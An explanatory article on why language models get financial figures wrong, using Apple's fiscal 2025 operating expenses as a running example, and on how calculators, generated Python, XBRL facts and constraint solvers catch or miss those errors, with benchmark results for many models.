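# Checking language-model calculations in finance with code, calculators and symbolic solvers

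## How a language model arrives at a financial figure

A language model produces text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Financial professionals use these models to read the reports that listed companies file with regulators, calculate totals and ratios from them, and draft valuations. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) point out in *VeriFin* that a fluent answer may rest on the wrong year, scale, sign, definition or source figure and still look plausible. Once someone puts the number into a spreadsheet or an investment memo, the error becomes hard to detect and trace.

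Engineers have therefore built checks around the model. Most are hybrid (or neurosymbolic) systems, in which a language model interprets the text and a deterministic program does the calculating or the checking. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Whether a check can catch an error depends on where the error arose.

### Digits as text

Before a language model processes a number, software splits it into tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads and writes. The splits are not based on place value. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's software groups digits in threes from the left, so 34550, written without a comma, becomes 345 and 50. Google's Gemma 3 receives the same number as five separate digits.

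The model then writes its answer from left to right, which is awkward for addition because carries move from right to left. Apple's income statement for fiscal 2025 lists two operating costs, 34,550 and 27,601, in millions of dollars. Someone adding them on paper starts at the right. The hundreds column makes 11, so they carry one into the thousands column, which makes 12, and carry one again. The leading digit is then 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A model that writes the total without any working has to produce that 6 first. Many models now write out intermediate steps, where they can work out the carries before answering, but Bie and colleagues still found errors on long sums in the reasoning models of 2025.

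To study how a language model adds, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and examined its internal state at each digit of the answer. They propose that the model holds a noisy, continuous estimate of the amount carried from the columns to the right, rather than an exact 0, 1 or 2, and that the whole-number part of the estimate becomes the carry. In Apple's sum, the columns to the right of the leading digit come to 4,550 + 7,601 = 12,151, or 1.2151 in units of ten thousand, so the correct carry is 1. Noise that pushed the estimate below 1 would lose the carry and give 52,151, which looks plausible but is $10 billion too low.

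On this account, a model is more likely to get a sum wrong when its estimate is close to a whole number, and the typical error is a digit that is off by one. Bie and colleagues found a similar weakness in much larger models. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes on long sums were wrong or missed carries in columns that came to 9 or 10. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers, in effect adding an extra zero to the end of one of them.

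Language models do arithmetic through structured internal computation rather than blind guessing. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that a wide range of models have separate circuits for different digit positions, and that intervening on those circuits changed individual digits of the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit precisely, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's written working is more generated text and need not describe the computation that produced the figure, which limits its value as evidence.

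A calculator applies one fixed procedure to whatever numbers it receives. Microsoft drew the same line inside Excel, in its help page for an experimental worksheet function that sent a cell's contents to a language model. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* told users to keep to ordinary formulas such as SUM for numerical calculations and to avoid AI-generated output in financial reporting. It also warned that a formula's result might change over time even with the same inputs. (The function never got beyond preview, and Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) gave 14 September 2026 as the date of its withdrawal.)

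Wrong figures also tend to appear without a warning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer scores nothing. A model without the right number therefore tends to give a plausible one.

### From the question to the decision

All the same, a five-digit sum is easy for a current model most of the time, and in financial work the sum is only one part of the job. Suppose someone asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. Hall and colleagues use this question as their worked example, and they blank out the total in the filing so that a model has to compute it. Apple's income statement gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

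| Fiscal year | Research and development | Selling, general and administrative | Total operating expenses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 34,550 | 27,601 | 62,151 |
| 2024 | 31,370 | 26,097 | 57,467 |
| 2023 | 29,915 | 24,932 | 54,847 |

Six steps lead from the question to a use of the answer, and a plausible error can enter at any of them.

1. Find the passage. The right one is the income statement in the annual report for the year that ended on 27 September 2025. But Apple's *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements* also contain a line for total operating expenses, and it reads 18,379. The label matches and the date at the top, 27 December 2025, has the right year in it. The figure covers three months of fiscal 2026.

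2. Pick the line item, period and unit. Three years stand side by side in the statement, and a slip of one column gives 57,467, the total for 2024. Reading millions as thousands leaves every digit correct and makes the amount a thousand times too small.

3. Choose the formula. Apple's total is research and development plus selling, general and administrative costs. Somebody could reasonably take "operating expenses" to include the cost of sales as well, which was 220,960, and arrive at 283,111. That number even agrees with the rest of the statement, since it equals net sales of 416,161 less operating income of 133,050.

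4. Compute. If the carry from the hundreds column goes missing, 62,151 becomes 61,151.

5. State the result. Apple's operating expenses grew by 4.8% in fiscal 2024 and by 8.2% in fiscal 2025, so a sentence that quotes both percentages and adds that cost growth slowed is false. GitHub Next's *GPT-4 with Calc*, an early experiment in giving a language model a calculator, records a real case of this kind. GPT-4 wrote that Gap had a larger relative increase in sales, at 2%, than lululemon, at 28%.

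6. Act on it. Imagine a fund that excludes companies whose operating expenses reach 15% of sales. Apple's ratio for fiscal 2025 is 14.93%. A program that rounds the ratio to 15% before it applies the limit will exclude Apple on the strength of a correct figure.

A calculator prevents errors only in the computing step. If the model enters 31,370 and 26,097 from the wrong year, the calculator will always return the correct sum, 57,467, but the answer will still be for the wrong year. Using a calculator may even make the mistake harder to spot, because a reader who redoes the sum will find no error.

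The remaining steps need a comparison with something outside the model's answer. The passage, line item, period and unit need to match the filing. The formula needs to match a definition, either the company's own breakdown of the total or a written standard. A program can compare the numbers in the final sentence with the calculated ons and recompute any claim that one is larger than another. This is worth doing even when code has produced the sum, because Bie and colleagues saw Gemini 2.5 Pro miscopy totals that its own script had calculated. Before the figure is acted on, somebody has to decide the limits, the rounding and who signs off, since no arithmetic tool will supply those.

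### Tools, filed facts and verdicts

A tool call is a language model's request to an outside program, such as a calculator, which returns a result to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes a loop of five steps. The application sends the model a question and a list of available tools. The model returns a request that names a tool and its inputs, here a calculator and the numbers 34550 and 27601. The application, not the model, runs the calculator and sends back their sum, 62151. The model then writes its answer or requests another tool. By default, the model can answer without calling a tool, so a developer who wants every sum to go through the calculator has to change that setting.

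Code execution means running a program that the language model has written and using its output in the answer. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* does this with Python in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and the model can rewrite a failing program until it runs. The model writes the calculation and Python evaluates it, a division of labour that GitHub Next described for GPT-4, which was poor at calculating but good at writing calculations. When asked how many years something growing at 30% a year takes to double, GPT-4 typically gave a wrong answer such as 2.53. When Python evaluated the formula GPT-4 wrote for the same question, the result was 2.64, which is correct. A program that runs without errors may still add the wrong numbers.

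Filings have their own machine-readable format, XBRL. Its basic element is the fact, which XBRL International's *XBRL Essentials* defines as a value attached to a concept (what the value measures), a period, a unit and the entity that reports it. For Apple's figure of 34,550 million, the concept is research and development expense, the period is the year to 27 September 2025, the unit is US dollars and the entity is Apple Inc. American companies must file the financial statements in their annual and quarterly reports (Forms 10-K and 10-Q) in a version of XBRL that both people and programs can read, according to *Inline XBRL* from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Grounding means tying each figure in a calculation to an identified source, with its period and unit. XBRL facts are convenient sources because they already include both.

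A constraint solver is a program that checks whether equations and conditions can all be true at once. Engineers use Microsoft Research's solver, presented in *Z3*, to verify and analyse software, and Hall and colleagues apply it to financial claims. Given Apple's two filed costs, the rule that the total is their sum, and a proposed total of 57,467, the solver finds that these cannot all be true.

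The proposed total in that example is a candidate answer, a figure that a language model has proposed but no check has yet accepted. Hall and colleagues call it an "untrusted claim". Accepting 57,467 as the total for fiscal 2025 would be a false accept, because that figure is wrong, and rejecting the correct total, 62,151, would be a false reject. Hall and colleagues report a false reject in which their system compared a correct fiscal 2025 answer with facts for fiscal 2026.

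A check can also abstain, meaning that it gives no verdict because it lacks a needed fact or formula. For example, if no filed figure for selling costs matches the year in question, the check has nothing to test the total against and should abstain. Somebody must then look the figure up or do without it. A low count of false accepts therefore means little on its own, because a check that abstained on every question would have none and still be useless.

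### Before, during and after the answer

Developers can put safeguards in three places. Before the model answers, they can control its inputs. Hall and colleagues restrict the search for evidence to the filing the question concerns, which would keep Apple's December quarter out of the results. Similarly, OpenAI's guide says that an application should use code to pass any value it already holds, rather than have the model fill it in. If a user picks "Apple" and "fiscal 2025" from a menu, the application can send both straight to the database, so the model cannot enter 2024 by mistake.

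While the model is answering, the safeguard is code, which does the calculation and leaves a record. GitHub Next counted this record among the method's benefits because people can audit the calculation separately from the prose. If the program contains 31,370 instead of 34,550, a reader can find the error, but only by checking the program against the filing.

A check made after the answer is worth little unless it is independent. Adding the model's own two inputs again would only confirm 57,467. Hall and colleagues' system looks up the facts in the filing and establishes the formula without reference to the candidate answer, which it uses only for the final comparison. Such a check has to find the facts, pick the period and choose the formula, and it can get any of these wrong, just as the model can. In their system a language model still reads the question and proposes the verification plan,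 although the values and formulas must come from other sources. In the false reject over fiscal 2026, the solver's logic was sound but the facts it received were for the wrong year.

A check must also finish before a person or program acts on the figure. If it runs after the figure has gone into a valuation, it can detect an error but is too late to prevent it from affecting the valuation. Rejecting a figure does not supply the right one, so a system with weak inputs and a strict final check will keep bad numbers out but leave many questions for a second attempt or a person.

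## How often the figures are wrong when nothing checks them

The error rate depends heavily on the step. The strongest models of late 2026 almost never miscalculate with two numbers of the size found in company accounts when they can write out their working. Mistakes become common when a model has to find the numbers in a long document, choose the right ones and combine several of them. The evidence is clearest for computing, the fourth of the six steps, because testers can isolate it by supplying the inputs.

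### Sums and products without a calculator

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, put 220 problems to ten language models, each problem a single sum or product of two whole numbers. There were 20 problems at each length. The commercial models ran on 31 October 2026 with a high reasoning setting, so they could work through a problem in writing, but they had no calculator. These are six of the results:

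| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (of 60) | Sums of 300 and 1,000 digits (of 40) | Products of 2- to 20-digit numbers (of 120) | All (of 220) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 37 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 36 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 27 | 120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 20 | 120 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 99 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 82 | 121 |

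Even in single dollars, Apple's net sales for fiscal 2025 have only twelve digits, so the top three models failed only at lengths that do not occur in accounts. Nine of Gemini's 13 failures were easy to see because the model ran out of the allowed length. The seven failures from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were all finished answers in the same form as the correct ones, with between one and 637 wrong digits. Each model tried each problem once, so a gap of a few problems between two models means little.

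Longer sums are wrong more often because each extra column is another chance for error. Bie and colleagues measured this on 2025 models with 100 sums at each length from one digit to a hundred, asking only for the answer. Errors in the risky columns, where the two digits add up to 9 or 10, looked largely independent. If each risky column goes wrong with probability $p$, a sum with $n$ of them is right with probability $(1-p)^n$. About 19% of the columns in random numbers are risky. So if $p$ were 1%, a five-digit sum, with about one risky column, would be right 99% of the time, and a hundred-digit sum, with about 19, would be right only 83% of the time.

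Digit grouping adds a separate difficulty. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, starting from the left, and it did better on numbers that divide evenly into such groups. It would receive Apple's cost of sales and operating expenses, 220960 and 62151, as 220 and 960, and as 621 and 51. The first group is in thousands in one number and hundreds in the other, so the model has to correct for the difference before adding them.

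Having a model write out its working can prevent many errors, but it uses more tokens and gives the model more chances to make new mistakes. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested Gemini 3 with minimal and with extended reasoning on elementary tasks involving whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. On longer inputs, extended reasoning raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0%. On shorter ones, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.4%, and each request used 21 times as many tokens.

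Products are harder than sums because the carries are larger. When three numbers are added, no column can carry more than 2. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) show that the tens column of 99 × 99 comes to 81 + 81 + 8 = 170, so it carries 17. They gave five small models 16,991 products of numbers with up to four digits, with no room for working. The best model got 60.8% right.

A finance department should worry more about how small the errors are. When Qwen3.5-2B, one of these models, got a multiplication wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. An error of that size would turn Apple's operating expenses of 62,151 into 61,467 or 62,835, and a reader who checks only the rough size of the figure would miss it. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of earlier studies, describes a similar pattern in which models tend to get the first digit of a product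 right but make mistakes in the middle and last digits.

The larger models now mostly avoid these errors. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025), no model tested in May 2025 could multiply two nine-digit numbers. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all seven test products right in each of five attempts. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the program that produced the original answer key had rounded the nine-digit product, so the first run marked models against a wrong figure.

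Even a perfect score on a sample is an estimate. Mohsenvand proves that when each step of a calculation can depend on all the earlier ones, as in a model's written working, no finite set of test problems can rule out an error on a longer problem. This matters less for accounts, because their numbers are short. Still, confidence in a model's arithmetic depends on how many problems someone has tried, rather than on its procedure, as it does for a calculator.

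All these results are for models working in text. The one model that Bie and colleagues allowed to run code did not show the steep decline with length, although it still made some errors.

The tests also used only two numbers at a time, while a real statement may need a dozen. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a language model that had all 14 numbers it needed but added them up to 48,154 instead of about 51,596, which is 7% too low. *TableRouter* (2026) gave three small models exactly the table rows they needed for 45 questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered 40.0% correctly, Llama-3.1-8B 37.8% and the newer Qwen3.5-9B 86.7%. These rates should not be applied to GPT-6.1 Sol, but they do show that a model may still make many errors when given the right evidence, which is what most search systems aim to provide.

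### Finding and reading the right figure

An often-quoted early result on the first two steps comes from FinanceBench, a set of questions about listed companies. Panda (2026) recounts in *FINVERBENCH* that in 2023 GPT-4-Turbo answered 81% of the questions wrongly or refused to answer, even with retrieval, meaning software that first searches the filings for relevant passages. The result is dated, since the model is three years old, and the 81% includes refusals, which don't put wrong numbers into a spreadsheet.

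Two later tests distinguish the kinds of error more clearly. Panda cites both as evidence that the accuracy of good models falls sharply on hard questions, but the original results of both tests are less severe.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (*FAITH*, 2025) took sentences from management's discussion of results in the annual reports of 453 S&P 500 companies. They hid a number in each sentence and asked models to restore it from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. Each answer needed a lookup, a comparison between periods, a calculation with two quantities (such as a margin), or a calculation with three or more.

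On the test Panda summarises, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.6% overall. It got 97.0% of the simple lookups right and eight of the ten calculations with three or more quantities, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got nine of the ten. Panda's summary mistakenly gives 95.6% as the top models' score on simple lookups and says they fell to near 0% on calculations with several variables. The scores of zero came from weaker models such as Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-small-24B. Ten questions are very few, however. On a smaller set labelled by financial experts, with eight calculations of this type, Gemini 2.5 Pro got six right and Claude Sonnet 4 only three.

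So the best models' accuracy does not collapse, but it probably declines, and the study's design may hide part of the decline. Zhang and colleagues kept a hidden number only if three models agreed that the context was enough to recover it, and those three were among the models they then tested. They acknowledge that this may have removed the hardest cases. Even if a model is 97% accurate on lookups, an analyst who has it pull 100 figures from a filing should expect about three to be wrong.

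Many of the errors were in the units. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right number 97.8% of the time but the right unit only 93.1%, so most of its wrong answers contained a correct number. Llama-3.3-70B often dropped the scale, writing $150 where the report had $150 million. Correcting this mistake alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

*FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on messier material, the spreadsheets in which private equity funds list the companies they have bought. Because real ones are confidential, the team, most of whom work at the Zurich company Qubera, built 24 synthetic files based on the layouts of eight real ones. They pasted each file into the prompt as plain text and asked each of ten model configurations about 500 questions.

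The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.4% of questions correctly overall and 82% on the largest file, which lists 152 companies in eight funds. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with reasoning switched on, fell from about 80% overall to 55% on that file. The average of all ten configurations on the file was 48.6%, which Panda mistakenly reports as the best model's score on complex spreadsheets.

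The type of question made at least as much difference as the file:

| Type of question | Example | All ten configurations | Best three |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lookup | How many funds are there? | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| Listing | List all companies in the newest fund | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Filtering | Which funds have unrealized investments? | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| Aggregation | Average value at entry, per fund | 53.7% | 76.2% |
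| Counting | Number of unrealized investments, per fund | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Sorting | List companies by earnings at entry | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Complex aggregation | Median ratio of net debt to earnings | 19.6% | 33.3% |

The counting row is surprising because counting needs no difficult arithmetic. Ravnik and colleagues think the models lost track of where one fund ended and the next began. Converting the spreadsheet to text had removed the bold type, colours and borders that mark those boundaries for a human reader, so some of these errors might disappear if the models saw the spreadsheet in another form.

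When an answer did not match exactly, a second stage of marking accepted numbers within 5% of the correct one, so $59.1 billion would pass as Apple's operating expenses even though it is $3 billion too low. The percentages in the table therefore don't measure how often figures were exactly correct.

Charts are a weak point for newer models too. The results published alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for AI tax agents, include a test on professional charts, such as share traders' candlestick charts and survival curves from medical trials. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%.

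### Choosing the formula and wording the answer

*FAITH* includes a case in which two models made an error in the third step but did the arithmetic correctly. A property fund had bought a 90% interest in a venture, and the venture had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. The hidden number was the price of the fund's interest. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both took 90% of $62.1 million and wrongly answered $55.9 million.

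The multiplication is correct, but the venture had borrowed part of the purchase price. A table in the report gave $7.2 million as an 18.1% share of the debt, so the whole debt was about $39.7 million. Subtracting that from the price leaves $22.4 million of equity, and 90% of that is $20.2 million, the figure in the report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to reach this figure.

Chains like this one get less reliable with every step. *V-FiLLM* (2026), a test built on synthetic financial spreadsheets, found that the number of chained steps was the main limit on accuracy. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a six-step chain right only 83% of the time.

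There is little evidence on the fifth step, stating the result, because these tests mostly mark the number and not the sentence around it. Ni describes "sign blindness", in which a model subtracting a larger number from a smaller one often gives the right digits but omits the minus sign. In an income statement, that turns a loss into a profit. The sorting results apply to any sentence that ranks companies by size. Even the best three configurations failed about a fifth of the sorting questions, and the true failure rate may be higher because the automatic part of the marking compared lists ignoring order.

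### What reaches clients and decisions

Two widely reported figures from September 2026 concern the last step, when somebody acts on the answer. Both come from companies that hope to win customers by worrying them.

AI models got financial questions wrong 57% of the time in a test by Saturn, a British firm that supplies AI to more than 750 financial advice firms. Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, on subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The 57% is the average failure rate of the 17 models still in use, and it rose to 88% on the hard questions.

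This failure rate mainly measures completeness. Generally incomplete answers made up 37.1% of the failures, and answers missing a figure, limit or deadline made up another 18.4%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1%. The models failed 46% of the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, so the rate can hardly be a measure of bad arithmetic. The test also did not involve company filings. The strict standard is defensible, since a client who never hears about a deadline may lose as much as one who gets a wrong figure, but it also suits a firm whose customers compete with free chatbots.

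Some personal finance questions have no single correct figure to check against. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study in which seven chatbots advised the same imaginary households. Claude recommended $37,500 in emergency savings, about $10,000 more than the others on average, and the researchers did not call either answer wrong.

The second figure comes from a survey by Macabacus, which sells software for preparing financial models and presentations. Of the professionals surveyed, 62% believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The headline of Randall (2026), *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, overstates this result, because Macabacus asked individuals, not firms, and their answers could include errors that never reached a client.

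The survey also did not count errors, so it cannot show how often wrong figures reach clients. Of those who believed that an error had got through, 46% chose the description "probably, but no one noticed", which is a suspicion rather than an observation. Randall gives the number of Macabacus users, 75,000, but not the number who replied. The survey is reasonable evidence that people in finance distrust their own review process, and some of that distrust is probably justified, since reviewers do miss errors.

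Neither company traced a wrong figure to a loss, a restated account or a refund. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) includes a warning that mistakes could cost users "tens of thousands of pounds", but this is a possible loss rather than an actual one. Ni writes that financial summarisation systems have produced "material misstatements" by miscopying or wrongly combining entries from earnings reports, but names no company, filing or amount.

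To document such a case, someone would have to show that the figure came from a model, that it was wrong when somebody used it, and that the right figure would have changed the decision. Each of these is hard to show. Suppose a lost carry turns Apple's operating expenses into $61,151 million. Operating income is then $1 billion too high, and the operating margin is 32.2% instead of 32.0%. An investor who buys on that basis and loses money will blame the market, the management or the forecast before checking the margin.

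Firms also quickly lose track of which figures came from a model. When an analyst pastes a number from a chat window into a spreadsheet, it has no formula behind it and looks the same as a number typed by hand. If a colleague spots a mistake before the report goes out, they will correct it like any other typo and record nothing. If a client spots it, the firm has good reason to settle quietly, and in private markets confidentiality agreements may cover the documents. When Macabacus asked what would give people more confidence in AI output, 27% chose a full audit trail of what the AI had changed. Without one, a firm that discovers a wrong figure a year later may be unable to tell whether a model or an analyst put it there.

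## Moving the arithmetic into code or a calculator

If a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the arithmetic is reliable, and the program, unlike a pasted figure, shows how the result was calculated. The model can still choose the wrong numbers or formula, as it can with a calculator.

### From a question to a program

Suppose someone asks how fast Apple's operating expenses grew in fiscal 2025. The model names the quantities it needs, gives each a value from the income statement, and writes the calculation using those names:

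```
opex_2025 = 62151   # millions of dollars
opex_2024 = 57467
increase = opex_2025 - opex_2024
growth = increase / opex_2024 * 100
print(round(growth, 2))
```

A Python interpreter runs the five lines and prints 8.15, because the increase of 4,684 is 8.15% of 57,467. This output becomes the answer, so the model never has to subtract or divide.

Researchers had models write small programs for financial questions before chatbots were common. *FinQA* (2021) is a dataset of questions that financial experts wrote about company reports, each with a program that produces the answer. *GPT-3 Models are Few-Shot Financial Reasoners* (2023) reports that the dataset has 8,281 questions on 2,789 report pages. It gives the sample program `multiply(divide(60, 243), const 100)`, which divides 60 by 243 and converts the result to a percentage, 24.7%. Division is the most common operation because analysts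 rely heavily on ratios.

A program in this language can also refer to an earlier result, where `#0` is the first one. Apple's growth would be `subtract(62151, 57467), divide(#0, 57467)`. These short programs are easy to compare, so the dataset's scoring covers both the final number and the program. *A Robustly Optimized Long Text to Math Models for Numerical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhang and Yu, 2022) describes the system that won a competition on these questions. It got 71.93% of the answers right, but only 67.03% of its programs were logically identical to the experts' versions. So for about five questions in a hundred, a different program gave the right number. Some of those programs may have been valid alternatives, while others may have reached the right number by luck.

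One example asks for the dividend rate on $60 million of preferred stock that pays about $3 million a year in dividends. The correct program divides 3 by 60, which gives 5%. One model instead wrote a program that adds 60 to 60 and divides by 2, which is valid but returns 60.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) moved to ordinary Python in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They put a few worked examples in the prompt of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and had it write Python for each new question, whereas Zhang, Zhang and Yu had trained their models on thousands of annotated programs. Codex answered 40.4% of the FinQA questions correctly when it reasoned and calculated in prose, and 64.5% when Python did the calculation.

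Meaningful variable names account for a little of that accuracy. The score fell to 61.6% when the programs used a, b and c instead, and to 58.9% when Codex had to write the whole calculation as a single equation. Names also help a reviewer, who can compare a line like `opex_2024 = 54847` with the filing in seconds, while a bare 54847 inside a long formula is easy to miss.

### Calculator, Python, vetted functions or algebra

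A four-function calculator performs one operation at a time. Calculating Apple's growth takes one call to subtract and another to divide, and the model has to copy 4,684 from the first result into the second call. The calculator's simplicity is a great advantage, because it cannot delete a file or run forever, and anyone can read its log. But it is clumsy for calculations with hundreds of steps.

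Chen and colleagues also compared Python with a calculator that corrected the equations in Codex's prose after the model had written them. On a set of school maths problems, the calculator raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.4%, while Python reached 71.6%. They attribute the calculator's smaller gain to the rigid way it processed the finished text. The result is therefore evidence against correcting prose afterwards, but weaker evidence about a model that calls a calculator as it works.

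Unrestricted Python can handle loops, tables and any formula the model can write, which suits analysts' unpredictable questions. But the model can make programming mistakes, and two requests for the same ratio may produce two different formulas. Running code that nobody has read is also a security risk. It could delete a directory, for example, so Chen and colleagues stopped the model from importing extra modules.

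A library of vetted functions leaves less of the choice of formula to the model. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library of 3,133 Python functions. GPT-4o drafted them from articles on the financial website Investopedia, and financial experts reviewed and corrected them.

One function calculates what an investor in a hedge fund keeps after fees. In one example, a fund starts with $120 million and earns 35%. It charges 2% of its year-end assets, plus 20% of whatever remains above a 5% minimum return. The function deducts the first fee before it calculates the second, so the investor's gain is $32.21 million. If a program calculated the second fee before deducting the first, the gain would be $31.56 million. With a vetted function, an expert decides the order once, and every later calculation uses it.

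Tang and colleagues used software to search the library for the three most relevant functions and add them to the prompt. GPT-4o then wrote its own program and did not have to call the functions. This raised its accuracy on their hardest questions from 83.2% to 91.6%. Adding ten passages from the original articles instead lowered accuracy slightly from the 83.2% baseline, to 81.9%, so the compact form of the functions seems to matter. The gain is probably inflated because the team had also used functions from the library to generate 908 of the benchmark's questions, so a firm whose questions go beyond its own library should expect a smaller improvement.

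Symbolic algebra is the most powerful of the four. SymPy, a Python library, keeps expressions exact, so Apple's growth stays as the fraction 4684/57467 until someone asks for a decimal. It can also solve an equation for an unknown, such as the interest rate implied by a series of payments.

In *SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025), the model writes its whole solution as a SymPy program with the reasoning in comments. The program also contains assertions, which stop it if a condition fails, for example if a length comes out negative. An extended version, SymCode+, returns any error message to the model and lets it try again, usually two or three times.

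The team removed these features one by one on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 65.0% with all of them and 61.7% without the retries. Its score fell to 58.5% when the assertions were also removed, and to 48.3% when ordinary numerical Python replaced SymPy. The model scored 51.6% by reasoning in prose, so running code without the other features didn't help on these problems. Company accounts need much less algebra, so SymPy's advantage over plain Python would probably be smaller there.

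### The same questions with and without code

Two more benchmarks compare models' accuracy when they reason in prose and when they write a program. *FinanceMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested 51 models, in versions available by August 2024, on 1,200 problems written for the benchmark that require college-level knowledge of finance. *XFINBENCH* (Zhang, Cao and Liao, 2025) tested 18 models on questions from three graduate textbooks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with each method.

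| Source and test | Model | Prose | Code |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chen and colleagues, FinQA | Codex | 40.4 | 64.5 |
| | GPT-4 | 58.2 | 74.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, test set | GPT-4o | 60.9 | 67.0 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.0 | 58.2 |
| | Mixtral-8x22B | 31.4 | 10.8 |
| Tang and colleagues, hard questions | GPT-4o | 65.6 | 83.6 |
| | OpenAI o1 | 81.1 | 89.1 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| | QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.5 | 61.8 |
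| Zhang, Cao and Liao, calculations without tables | OpenAI o1 | 62.0 | 51.4 |
| | GPT-4o | 47.0 | 44.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.4 | 40.7 |
| Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues, olympiad problems | GPT-5-nano | 63.2 | 76.8 |

Code helps most when the calculation is long. In tests by Tang and colleagues, using code raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 86.8% to 88.1% on easy questions, which need fewer than two operations on average, but by 18 points on hard questions, which need about ten. It also cut the total tokens used on the hard questions from 173,000 to 54,000.

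Models that already reason well in prose gain less from using code. With code, DeepSeek-R1 scored two points higher on the hard questions and about one point lower on the medium ones. The newest model in the table dates from 2025, and code probably improves accuracy less for the leading models of late 2026, which rarely miscalculate with figures of the size found in accounts.

The worst results come from models that cannot write working programs. Mixtral-8x22B lost two-thirds of its accuracy after the switch to code, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to programs that failed to run. Switching to code tended to lower a model's score if fewer than 60% of its programs ran. Once more than 80% ran, accuracy depended mainly on the model's reasoning. A crashed program and a wrong figure count as equally wrong in these accuracy scores, but a crash is much less serious for a finance department because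 it leaves no number to paste into a report.

Zhang, Cao and Liao write that code made most of their models worse at calculations, and they also blame programs that did not run, but their results are more mixed. On questions without tables, 14 of the 18 models did worse with code if only exact matches count. If answers within 0.5% count as correct, as in the table above, nine did better and nine did worse. A program that prints 8.1508 when the textbook has 8.15 might fail an exact match, which may explain some of the difference. Even with the tolerance, o1 lost more than ten points.

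The test by Zhao and colleagues may have favoured code because it limited every answer to 512 tokens, which could have cut off some of the longer solutions in prose.

SymCode's advertised gain of up to 13.6 points comes from the olympiad result. It is the largest gain for any of three models on any of three sets of competition problems, none of which involve finance. It is also measured against the simplest way of reasoning in prose. Compared with a method that explores several lines of reasoning, which scored 68.0%, the gain is 8.8 points. On an easier set, GPT-5-nano scored slightly lower with SymCode (90.8%) than without it (93.4%).

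Later work on the FinQA questions suggests that once a program does the arithmetic, the next thing to improve is the model's input. In *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick out the relevant facts from each report. A second component chose worked examples to suit the question from a pool of 50 representative ones, and GPT-4 then wrote the Python. This system got 75.32% of the answers right. When the team reran the method of Chen and colleagues with GPT-4, it got 69.38%, compared with 74.0% in the original paper. Both systems ran Python, so the gain of about six points over the rerun came from the facts and examples GPT-4 received rather than from more reliable arithmetic. The rerun also shows that the same method can give noticeably different results when another team runs it.

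### Programs that run and are wrong

Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong that Codex had produced by writing code, on questions about tables and text in financial reports. They did not list arithmetic as a cause of error. The program had the wrong values in 47% of cases, the wrong logic in 33%, and both in 15%. The remaining 5% of answers were correct.

Two small changes to the Apple program show how easily this happens. If the fourth line divides by `opex_2025`, the program prints 7.54. If the program uses the fiscal 2023 total of 54,847 as the base, it prints 13.32, which is the growth over two years instead of one. Both versions run without an error message. The first error is harder to catch because 7.54% is close enough to the right answer that it could look plausible to someone with a rough idea of Apple's growth.

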